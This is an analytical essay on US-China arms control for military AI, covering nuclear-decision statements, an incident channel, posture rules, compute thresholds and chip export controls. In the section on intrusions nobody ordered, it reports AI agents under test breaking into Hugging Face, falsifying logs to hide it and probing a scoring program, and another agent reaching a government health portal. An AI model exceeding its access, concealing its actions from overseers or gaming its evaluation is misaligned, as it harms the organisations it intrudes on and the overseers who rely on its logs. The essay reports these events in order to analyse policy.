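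## Agreements on the use and conduct of AI

If the danger of an AI adviser depends largely on how officers treat its answers, governments could write rules for the officers rather than restrict the model. Vaynman and Volpe recommended managing behaviour in this way, and American and Chinese diplomacy since 2024 has mostly taken the same approach.

### Human control over nuclear decisions

The United States and China first tried to discuss AI as a danger in itself when their delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) cites four attendees who said the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the newspaper that China naturally sees American proposals to limit a capability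 as "a trap".

Six months later, in Peru, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons," according to the White House. So a rule on use was easier to agree on than a discussion of dangerous capabilities, though it also required much less of either side.

The statement is not legally binding, and it requires only that a person make the decision to use nuclear weapons. It would let software assess a warning, rank targets and draft the order, so it is narrower than the Los Angeles Times's description of it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. It also sets no minimum time for deciding, so a government whose leaders had two minutes to accept or reject a program's advice could still claim to comply.

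If a government promises not to let a machine decide whether to launch, a rival has almost no way to check that it is keeping the promise. The clearest evidence of a violation would be a launch that nobody had ordered. Leaders have their own reasons to keep the decision in human hands, and when they already want to keep the promise, it needs little policing. But those reasons are weakest for a government that expects to lose its leaders in a first strike, which is also the government most likely to alarm its rival.

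Presidents Trump and Xi may have gone further when they met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions" made by AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He added that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The two statements differ in scope. Taken literally, the first would forbid automatic missile defences, which have selected and fired at targets without human input for decades, while the reach of the second depends on which actions count as major.

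The Chinese account was more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi's call for AI to always remain under human control. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* noted on November 20 that the United States had not yet published its account of the talks. An interview is a poor substitute for an agreed text, especially when armed forces are buying more autonomous weapons. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that the Pentagon announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

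Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen promising a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that the declaration gave no time frame, and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply.

### Rules for ships, and for ships without crews

The Incidents at Sea Agreement is an older example of how a rule on conduct can work. In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships shadowed each other at close range, pointed weapons at each other and sometimes collided. The American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days in May 1967. The two governments signed the agreement in Moscow on May 25, 1972.

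It required ships watching the other side to stay far enough away to avoid a collision. Ships could not simulate attacks by aiming weapons at passing ships, or shine searchlights on their bridges. Pilots had to take great care near the other side's ships and could not practise attacks on them. Each side would normally give three to five days' notice of activities that endangered shipping or aircraft, and would report collisions through naval attachés. The two sides would meet every year to review how the agreement was working.

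The agreement did not limit either side's fleet or involve inspections aboard ships. Each side could detect violations because the endangered crew could photograph them. Most violations were also minor. A ship that came too close usually caused no more than a fright or a dented hull, so the complaint could wait until the attaché handled it. Violations of rules on behaviour often become apparent only after the damage is done, but this delay matters much less when the damage is small.

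The navies kept up their consultations during the hostile early 1980s, and officers credited the agreement with making encounters safer, though improved relations in the 1970s probably helped too. The agreement was written for the high seas and could not settle disputes about where ships were allowed to go. In February 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones that were asserting a right of passage through Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea.

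The United States and China have a looser 1998 agreement to consult on maritime safety. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that their officers met under it from November 18 to 20 and reviewed how each side had followed the rules for encounters at sea and in the air. But according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*, the meetings stopped in August 2022, after the US House Speaker visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024. The officers therefore went twenty months without meeting under the agreement, while tension around Taiwan was unusually high. Cancelling a meeting is an easy way for a government to show displeasure, and an AI dialogue would be just as easy to cancel.

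In a 2021 report for the Center for a New American Security, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an autonomous incidents agreement modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would set rules for how autonomous military systems behave near the other side's forces. The idea suits uncrewed boats and aircraft well, because a rival can film a boat's course and speed whether or not anyone is aboard.

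Writing the rules would be harder, because the 1972 agreement relied on captains' judgment and never fixed a minimum distance, but a program needs something closer to a number. If the minimum were 1,000 metres, two boats approaching head-on at 30 knots each would cover that in 32 seconds, leaving little time for an officer ashore to take over. A rival that knew the number could also push the boat off course by repeatedly approaching to just over 1,000 metres.

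A year without incidents would also be less reassuring than it is with human crews. An admiral can replace a reckless captain, but a fault in a program may affect every boat that runs it, and an update can change how a whole fleet behaves overnight. Governments do not appear to have taken up the proposal.

### The incident channel of September 2026

Claude Mythos Preview helped bring the United States and China back to talks on AI. In May 2026, officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm about the model in both capitals had led to quiet discussions of an emergency channel. The two countries held a first dialogue on AI in September during their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi visited Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for incidents.

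ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the American and Chinese official texts. Each government agreed to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to establish a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The governments used different names for the technology, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence". The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese text.

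The agreement between the United States and China obliges them to talk again and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share. Each government can see whether the other attends meetings and responds on the channel, but not which incidents the other decides not to report.

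The threshold for using the channel will affect how often and how early governments call. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that a likely trigger is an autonomous agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold could produce many calls about minor intrusions. Chan's would produce few, but a government might not report an agent inside a network until it had done damage.

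In a speech on November 10, Bessent said that the two sides also expected to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that he expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi discussed AI there. Press reports up to November 22 describe their conversation but no separate session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the two sides compared testing methods in some other way.

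### The case for judging applications

Philosophers and engineers have made a more general case for rules about particular uses. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue against regulating "AI" as such, even within the armed forces. They sort military AI by purpose, such as processing intelligence, recommending targets, steering a weapon in the last moments before it strikes, controlling swarms, managing supplies and doing office work. An objection to one use often doesn't apply to another. For example, a commander's tendency to trust a machine too much is a serious worry when software recommends targets, but much less of one when it schedules deliveries of spare parts.

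This approach avoids much of the trouble with general-purpose models. A treaty could forbid software from authorizing a nuclear launch without forbidding the model that also writes the air force's training manuals. But Wood and colleagues admit that one can rarely tell from a system alone whether its use is permissible, and that context and limits on use usually matter more. They leave context out to keep the article to a manageable length, although for questions of stability it includes most of what a rival would want to know.

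In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a draft dated November 3, Lundgren and Wood (2026) try to make definitions precise enough for such rules. They start by defining an autonomous weapon system broadly, as a machine-based weapon system that can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. Negotiators would then add terms as needed, which could specify how autonomous the system is, in which functions, and whether its designers meant it to attack people or objects. A rule could then distinguish a weapon that finds and fires at people from one that only tracks an incoming missile after an officer has chosen it.

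They also describe how states can define terms to suit their own interests. In 2017 Britain's Ministry of Defence defined autonomous systems as those that can understand "higher-level intent and direction", and declared that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons. Delegates at Geneva in 1932 used definitions in a similar way. Britain has since replaced its definition. A UN expert group has agreed on its own definition of lethal autonomous weapons, but Lundgren and Wood find it too broad, because a system built only to shoot down machines could qualify if debris fell on an inhabited area.

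Lundgren and Wood keep the distinction between offence and defence as a rough guide, though they accept that it is hard to draw cleanly because it depends on how a weapon is used. They treat mobility as one clue, since a gun fixed to a base usually defends that base, while a weapon meant to attack somewhere else normally has to move. This is sensible for a battlefield but gives the wrong answer for nuclear forces. The multiple-warhead missile in a silo is the standard example of a destabilizing weapon, yet it never moves before launch, and the missile submarine is stabilizing largely because it moves. Mobility also doesn't help classify software that breaks into networks.

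### When the use changes

The use of an AI system can change quickly. In one of Lundgren and Wood's examples, commanders send out armed autonomous drones only to look for the enemy. When the drones find enemy positions, their human overseers switch them to reconnaissance and strike. Under a definition based on the purpose of the deployment, the drones would become weapons in mid-flight, which Lundgren and Wood consider absurd. They prefer to classify a system by what its designers built it to do.

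That repairs the definition, but a rival watching the drones still has the same problem. It may be able to see the drones' missiles, but it cannot see the instruction. Classifying by design is also close to classifying by capability, and it works because someone designed the drone as a weapon. A language model has no such purpose. It is more like the self-driving car in another of their examples, which an insurgent uses to ram the gates of a base. They would call it a car being used as a weapon. A rule on cars would be too broad, and a rule on ramming gates would help only after an attack.

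A general-purpose model can change uses even faster than the drones can. Suppose a military cyber unit has a system that searches its own networks for flaws. The unit could point it at a rival's network by giving it a new instruction and a new address, without moving anything or changing the model. The rival might not find out until it discovers the intruder or its command network fails.

A rule on use can still do some good in these conditions. Officers tend to follow written rules even when foreigners cannot check, and a rule gives them grounds to refuse an order that would break it. It also makes a violation harder to excuse once someone discovers it. But these benefits depend on institutions inside each country, so they will do little to reassure a rival that doubts those institutions.

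### Intrusions that nobody ordered

A rule on use also assumes that someone is using the system for something. In July 2026, agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents were involved and that they tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs. METR, which investigated, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. VOA reports that Australia later called this a breach of a government health data portal.

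No one is known to have ordered the agents into Hugging Face. OpenAI was using them for a safety exercise, so under a treaty that banned using AI to attack other countries' computers, there would have been no attacker to name. Australia also had good reason to believe it was an accident, because it is an American ally.

Suppose the July agents had entered the Chinese defence ministry's network instead. The ministry would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders from a leading American company hiding their activity. Concealment normally suggests intent, and few officials would have guessed that a scoring program was the explanation. The attack lasted from July 11 to 13, but OpenAI did not work out until July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. If Beijing had called Washington on July 14, American officials could have honestly denied any involvement, then had to retract the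 denial a week later.

Rivals also tend to blame each other's models. Frudd quotes Bessent as saying in his November interview that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, but the agents in both of these incidents were OpenAI's. The country a model comes from is weak evidence of who directed it, especially when anyone can download the weights.

A working communication channel could help, and a simple calculation shows how much depends on what happens before anyone uses it. Suppose a government believes that 80 of every 100 serious intrusions from its rival's territory are deliberate and 20 are accidents. A warning from the rival raises the chance that an intrusion was an accident, but the rival might also send false warnings to cover real attacks. The percentages in the table are invented.

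| Accidents the rival reports promptly | Deliberate attacks it disguises with a false warning | Chance of an accident, after a warning | Chance of an accident, after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | None | 100% | 2% |
| 90% | 10% | 69% | 3% |
| 30% | 10% | 43% | 16% |

In the third row, developers often find out too late or do not tell their government, and even after a warning, an accident is no longer the more likely explanation. In the top row, silence on the channel becomes strong evidence of an attack, which would be dangerous if the company had not noticed the accident yet. Triolo says in VOA that before the channel can work, each government will need a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents.

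### Rules on posture

A rule on posture would have applied earlier. For example, a containment rule might require developers to keep agents with strong hacking skills cut off from the internet during tests. OpenAI could have broken such a rule before anything reached Hugging Face, whether or not anyone intended an attack.

An AI system's posture includes how ready it is to act, what it can reach, whose permission it needs and what constrains it. A promise to fly the armed drones near a border only for reconnaissance is a rule on use, and the operator can break it with one instruction. A promise to keep them at least 100 km from the border is a rule on posture. A drone that flies at 200 km an hour needs half an hour to cover that distance, so the neighbour gets some warning whatever the operator intends. Radar can also show whether the drones are keeping their distance, though identifying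 the armed ones may require closer inspection.

Some parts of posture are much easier to show to a rival than others.

| Part of posture | What an owner could show | What would remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness | Drones in storage, aircraft on the ground, crews off alert | Software agents that can start work at once |
| Access | A test site or weapon with no connection to outside networks | Another copy of the model somewhere else |
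| Human authorization | A physical switch or key between the software and the weapon; exercises with foreign observers | How carefully people judge the advice, and what their wartime orders say |
| Containment | A joint test of the barriers, or an outside auditor's report on past incidents | Whether the barriers would hold a more capable model |

Physical constraints are the best candidates for demonstration. START II, which never entered into force, would have required Russia to pour concrete into the SS-18 silos it reused, so the United States would not have had to rely on a promise about their use. A launch circuit that stays open until two officers turn keys would serve a similar purpose, and an inspector could examine it without seeing the model's weights. The inspection would show only how that weapon was wired that day, and its owner could rewire it later. But rewiring many launchers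 takes longer than changing an instruction and is more likely to be noticed.

An officer's approval of a target does not show that the officer exercised judgment. An officer who approves 300 targets proposed by software in an eight-hour shift has 96 seconds for each. With 3,000 targets, the officer has less than ten seconds for each. A foreign observer would see the same person at the same desk in both cases, and either would satisfy a rule that humans must be involved. Governments could agree on a minimum time per decision, but each would suspect the other of abandoning it in a war, when the pressure to go faster would be greatest.

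Software posture is the hardest to demonstrate. A state could let a rival confirm that one data centre has no outside connection, and the rival might learn something about the models built there by monitoring training runs. Neither would show whether a cyber unit elsewhere had standing permission to enter the rival's command network. Showing the barriers around an agent in enough detail to convince a suspicious inspector could also help the inspector's government attack those barriers. In July, OpenAI took a week to learn that its agents had got out of its own test site, even though it had full access to the site.

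## Compute thresholds as a substitute for judging capabilities

Some regulators and arms control experts have turned from capabilities to training compute, because they can at least count it. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips and a building with the power and cooling to run them. A rival can see a data centre that large, though it cannot see the orders a government gives its cyber unit.

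*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives four reasons for using compute thresholds. More compute has generally produced more capable models. Developers can estimate how much they will use before they start training. Outsiders such as cloud companies may be able to check the amount without seeing how the model works. And because compute is expensive, a threshold mostly affects well-funded companies.

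Developers can calculate training compute from the hardware or from the model. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, and it uses 40 percent of that capacity. Together the chips do 4 × 10^18 useful operations a second and reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. For most language models, a common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By this rule, the models in *Deep Ignorance*, with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens, each took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or roughly 1/440 of 10^25. Erben and colleagues propose that companies report both figures, since a large gap between them could expose a false report.

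### The European threshold

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The Commission's *Recital 111* defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The count covers all computation meant to improve the model before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data.

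A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, then requires the company to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack, and test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses.

The company can contest the classification under the procedure in the European Commission's *Article 52* by arguing that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that this argument must rest on the model's capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. It may consider the model's training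 data, number of users, kinds of input and output, autonomy and the tools it can use. For models that run agents, the European Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

So the EU uses the compute count to decide whom to question first, rather than as a real substitute for judging capabilities. An earlier paper, also called *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), recommends using compute this way, as an initial filter, and accepts that it is an imperfect proxy for risk.

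The law also has little to do with stability between rivals. It exempts AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, although Verfassungsblog points out that national security is hard to separate from public security in practice. The Commission has to publish a list of the models it classifies as systemic risks, but a foreign defence ministry could not learn from it how any European army uses them.

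### How a threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, an ability that once took 10^25 FLOP takes

*C* = 10^25 / *r^t*

after *t* years. The last column of the table shows how many of the chips described above could do the training in 29 days.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years | Chips needed after two years |
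|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10,000 |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1,100 |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 280 |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10^23 | 3.9 × 10^22 | 39 |

The lowest of these rates is close to a 2024 estimate by researchers at Epoch AI. They found that the compute needed for a given level of language modelling had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. Their 95 percent interval for the halving time ran from 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to yearly reductions of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. The two faster rates in the table are assumptions, included because the estimate used models from before 2024 and newer training methods may have sped up the decline. Better evidence will be hard to get, since Erben and colleagues describe the necessary experiments as prohibitively expensive.

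The uncertainty matters to inspectors because a hall with 10,000 chips is an industrial site, while 39 chips fit in a few cabinets in an ordinary office building, where nobody would find them by satellite.

A regulator who wanted to keep catching models with the same ability would have to lower the threshold every year. Erben and colleagues recommend raising it instead, to 10^26 FLOP, because the current threshold would catch too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They want it to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which is about as many as a regulator could examine properly. One of their suggestions is to keep the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run.

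Raising the threshold as training compute grows would keep it near the leading models, but it would no longer correspond to a fixed level of danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* puts the growth of training compute at about four times a year. If the threshold rises at that rate while the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the ratio between them grows by a factor of 12 every year and 144 every two years. If a model able to disable a command network sat exactly at the threshold today, an equally able one could be far below it by the treaty's first review.

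A compute threshold is easier to justify if the aim is to learn about new abilities early. Erben and colleagues note that companies have tended to use efficiency gains to build larger models rather than to spend less. The first model to acquire a new ability is therefore likely to be very large, and a threshold can cover it even if later models with the same ability use too little compute to reach the threshold. Governments also have less reason to be surprised by those later models, since the first has already shown that the ability exists.

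### Compute spent after training

Training compute has become a less reliable guide to capability, even for the largest training runs. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier and was weaker on most tasks. Erben and colleagues say the link between capability and the compute used in initial training has weakened, partly because reasoning models do more of their computation when someone uses them.

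A threshold on training compute does not count the computation used to run a model after training. Suppose the company with 10,000 chips has trained a model with 100 billion parameters and now runs it. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, or 2 × 10^11 operations. Running a model usually uses chips less efficiently than training does, so suppose they run at only 4 percent of their peak speed. They would produce about 2 million tokens a second. AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens for one attempt at its 32-step network attack. The company could produce that many every 50 seconds, enough for about 1,700 attempts a day.

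Counting chips avoids part of the problem, because a state's chips limit both how much it can train and how much it can run. But chips used to run models can be spread across many smaller sites, while a big training run works best when its chips are close together and tightly connected. A cap on chips would also limit the use of AI throughout an economy, which governments would find much harder to accept than a rule about a few dozen training runs.

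### A treaty to declare large training runs

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how the United States and China could use a compute threshold if both wanted some protection from surprise. Under its hypothetical agreement, neither country could start a training run above a certain size on covered chips without declaring it in advance and allowing monitoring. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that are hard to alter undetected. A jointly governed body would compare these records with lists of chips and could ask for access if something looked wrong. Neither country would have to stop building larger models.

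Daley got his title and much of his argument from nuclear testing. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Inspections would have helped, but they would also have given spies an opportunity. Neither number came from a scientific calculation. Later that year the two sides signed a treaty that did not ban underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

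He thinks a compute agreement would face the same trouble in the form of a loop:

1. A country fears that inspectors will learn its secrets, so it limits their access.
2. With less access, the other country is less sure that it is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement in the second country use that doubt to demand stricter checks.
4. Stricter checks need more access, which makes the first country more afraid of spying.

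A hypothetical Chinese cluster of 100,000 chips like those above shows how the loop could begin. The cluster could do about 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, so a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP would use about a tenth of its monthly capacity. If China supplied only monthly totals, accurate to within 10 percent, the run could fall within the margin of error. Hourly records would probably expose it, but they would also show American analysts how often the laboratory runs experiments, when its equipment breaks down and how quickly the country could switch its chips to military work.

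Better software for analysing the records might find the hidden run in cruder data, but it could also infer more secrets from the same data, including data the other side stored years ago. Daley concludes that better monitoring could make an agreement harder to reach.

His loop is a chain of plausible steps drawn from a few historical cases, and he does not estimate how strong each step is. The loop can also end, as it did in 1963 with a narrower treaty. Negotiators could weaken the loop by choosing a high threshold. At 10^26 FLOP, a hidden run would occupy the whole Chinese cluster for a month, and fairly crude records would show that the cluster had done nothing else. But a high threshold misses more of the models that efficient training makes possible. Each time negotiators lowered the threshold to make up for better algorithms, they would need more detailed records, which would restart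 the argument about spying.

Daley proposes designing monitoring so that evidence of compliance can be separated from everything else, which he calls filterability. The inspected country could check what the inspectors had collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but he says nobody has shown that this would work against a determined state. He also wants scientists from both sides to test the methods together before governments fix their positions. Seismologists did this for nuclear tests, and it took two decades. Even at the slowest rate in the table, an AI threshold would be badly out of date in far less time than that.

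### Size without direction

Even if all these difficulties went away and each government knew exactly how much compute the other had used, it would know roughly how much its rival could do but not what the rival intended. The same cluster can be used to design drugs one month, improve online advertising the next and search for flaws in military networks after that. Hickey notes that the computing resources used for climate models could equally support simulations for military planning.

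Missile counts were more informative than compute thresholds, because each new ten-warhead missile put a predictable number of silos at risk. There is no way to calculate how many silos, submarines or command posts a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would put at risk.

This makes a large cluster poor evidence of hostile plans. Imagine a government that thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its rival is preparing AI for a surprise attack. A rival with such plans would build a huge cluster 90 percent of the time, but a purely commercial rival would do so 80 percent of the time. When the government sees the cluster, its estimate should rise only from 10 percent to about 11. If it saw a weapon that a peaceful rival would build only 5 percent of the time, the estimate would rise to 67 percent. (The percentages are invented.)

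A government may not reason so calmly. If its generals assume that every big cluster serves the army, this one will alarm them, and they may plan to sabotage it or build a bigger one. If they think it is a bank's computer centre, they won't react. The cluster becomes stabilizing or destabilizing only once rivals form beliefs about it, and the number of operations it performs does little to determine those beliefs.

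Regulators can tie a compute threshold more closely to capabilities by also considering the type of training data. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but Hickey notes that it set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. This approach could work for specialized models, whose training data indicates what they are likely to be good at. But when a model is trained on nearly everything, its data doesn't suggest any particular capability. An army could also train a model on its own secret files without telling an inspector what they were.

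### The value of advance warning

Defenders of compute monitoring can reasonably answer this objection by pointing out that a government benefits from hearing about a new model early, even if it doesn't know what the model is for. If it learns in March that a rival will finish an unusually large model in July, it can spend the spring patching its networks, checking its launch procedures and asking questions. These precautions make sense whether the model turns out to be a weapon or a better search engine. Daley claims no more than this. He calls compute a warning indicator and says plainly that his agreement would not govern capability.

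A declaration would come before anything had gone wrong, unlike a report through the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up. Erben and colleagues recommend that companies notify regulators when they commit computing power to a training run, typically three to four weeks before it starts. If training took three months, a rival would have nearly four months' notice before it ended. By Acton's timescales, that is enough time to disperse forces and perhaps to move some of them, but not to build new ones.

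The warning would contain little detail. Anthropic says it did not specifically train Claude Mythos Preview to exploit software, so a declaration before training could hardly have mentioned that skill. Erben and colleagues think early notifications may be of limited use for assessing risk because the model does not exist yet. The declaring country would have to add test results later, which would bring back all the problems of joint testing.

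Whether the warning calms either side also depends on how long they expect a lead to last. If neither expects a short lead to last, an announcement gives both of them time to adjust. But if a government believes that the first country to train a certain model will gain a permanent advantage, it will treat a declaration as a deadline for catching up or interfering. Daley recognizes that the leading country would have no reason to join in that case, since warning would only weaken its position. His agreement therefore offers the least when rivals most fear losing the race. It is most likely between rivals who already think they can live with each other's progress, and it could still help them avoid misunderstandings.

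### The case for denying chips instead

Michaela Dodge, of the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies, reject agreements of this kind altogether. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap. They point out that one model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, with no change that an inspector could see. The real competition, in their view, is over chips, factories, talent and energy. The United States and its allies control many of these inputs for now, and should deny them to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. (A note explains that Claude largely wrote the part of the article that contains this argument, from ideas in a conversation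 with one of the authors, who then edited it.)

The article's description of general-purpose models is largely right and is a good argument against a treaty that lists capabilities, but it does not show that denial is the answer. According to the article, computing time, model weights, talent and electricity are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings." Yet export controls are a ceiling on what a rival can obtain, and officials have to track chips to enforce them. The article itself shows how hard this is, reporting that Singapore charged three men in 2025 over servers with restricted chips and that at least eleven Chinese entities sought access to such chips through cloud services.

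They could answer, correctly, that it's easier to stop a chip at the border than to monitor it inside China. Hickey notes that only one company, ASML, can make the most advanced lithography machines needed for the newest chips, and that it has few customers. A government that controls this bottleneck can act without its rival's permission. But the same bottleneck would help a treaty, because records of who bought the machines and chips would give inspectors a starting point. If governments can trace these inputs well enough to deny them to a rival, that tracing can also support at least a modest agreement to declare large training runs.

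Dodge and Hochberg also make a political argument, which would hold even if AI were as easy to count as missiles. They expect China to cheat while American courts make American companies comply, and they think China wants AI arms control because it is behind and would gain if everyone slowed down. The concern about cheating is serious, and Daley's agreement would have to withstand it. The claim about slowing down does not apply to his agreement, which would let both sides train models of any size. Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty, their main historical example, were well known, as they say, and went unpunished because other governments lacked the will to act. The same problem could undermine export controls, which also depend on governments being willing to enforce them.

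Denying access to computing power has the same main weakness as a compute threshold, which is that it doesn't distinguish one kind of capability from another. Hickey calls limits on computing a coarse tool because they tend to reduce civilian and military capacity together, and they may even reduce civilian capacity more. He expects most military systems to run on older, tougher chips, since armies often need durability and security more than speed, while hospitals and software companies want the latest chips. Military research and intelligence analysis are exceptions, and they may be the most important military uses.

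Denying a rival computing power, like setting a compute threshold, becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a rival that has a tenth of the computing power and learns the new methods needs about 25 months to match today's best model. At six times a year it needs about 15 months, and at sixteen times about 10. Dodge and Hochberg mention DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that its makers reportedly trained for under $6 million, though they believe it learned from the outputs of Western models. Either way, chip restrictions did not prevent it. Dodge and Hochberg say estimates of how long the bottlenecks will last range from five to ten years, and that only strict controls would get the United States to the longer end.

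### How a rival may read denial

A state that loses access to chips has to guess whether the other side only wants to keep dangerous tools from its army or wants to keep the state weak permanently. If China sees even proposed limits as a trap, as Jake Sullivan suggested, it is unlikely to see export controls, which are imposed without its agreement, as more benign. Dodge and Hochberg give Beijing reason to draw the second conclusion, because they call for "technical overmatch and escalation dominance," meaning a lead large enough to prevail at each stage of a growing conflict.

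This reading is most dangerous in a state with exposed forces. In the earlier first-strike arithmetic, an expected loss *L* from continued peace lowers the threshold for striking to (*F* − *L*)/(*S* − *L*). Suppose denial raises *L* from 0 to 10 because the state now expects to fall steadily behind.

| | Threshold before denial | Threshold after denial |
|---|---|---|
| State with secure forces (*F* = 80, *S* = 100) | 80% | 78% |
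| State with exposed forces (*F* = 20, *S* = 100) | 20% | 11% |

The same export controls barely affect the first state but nearly halve the second state's threshold. These figures are illustrative, and a chip ban falls far short of a nuclear crisis. A denied state is far more likely to smuggle chips, steal designs or build its own factories. If it manages to build them, the United States can no longer trace the state's chips through American suppliers.

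Dodge and Hochberg would probably accept much of this and still favour denial. Like Colin Gray, whose book against arms control they cite, they think the conflict comes from the rivals' political aims, and that the United States needs an advantage to deter China. They are not trying to make both sides feel safe. If denial kept China years behind, American networks might well be safer during those years, but only one side would gain, and only until China had the chips or learned to do without them.
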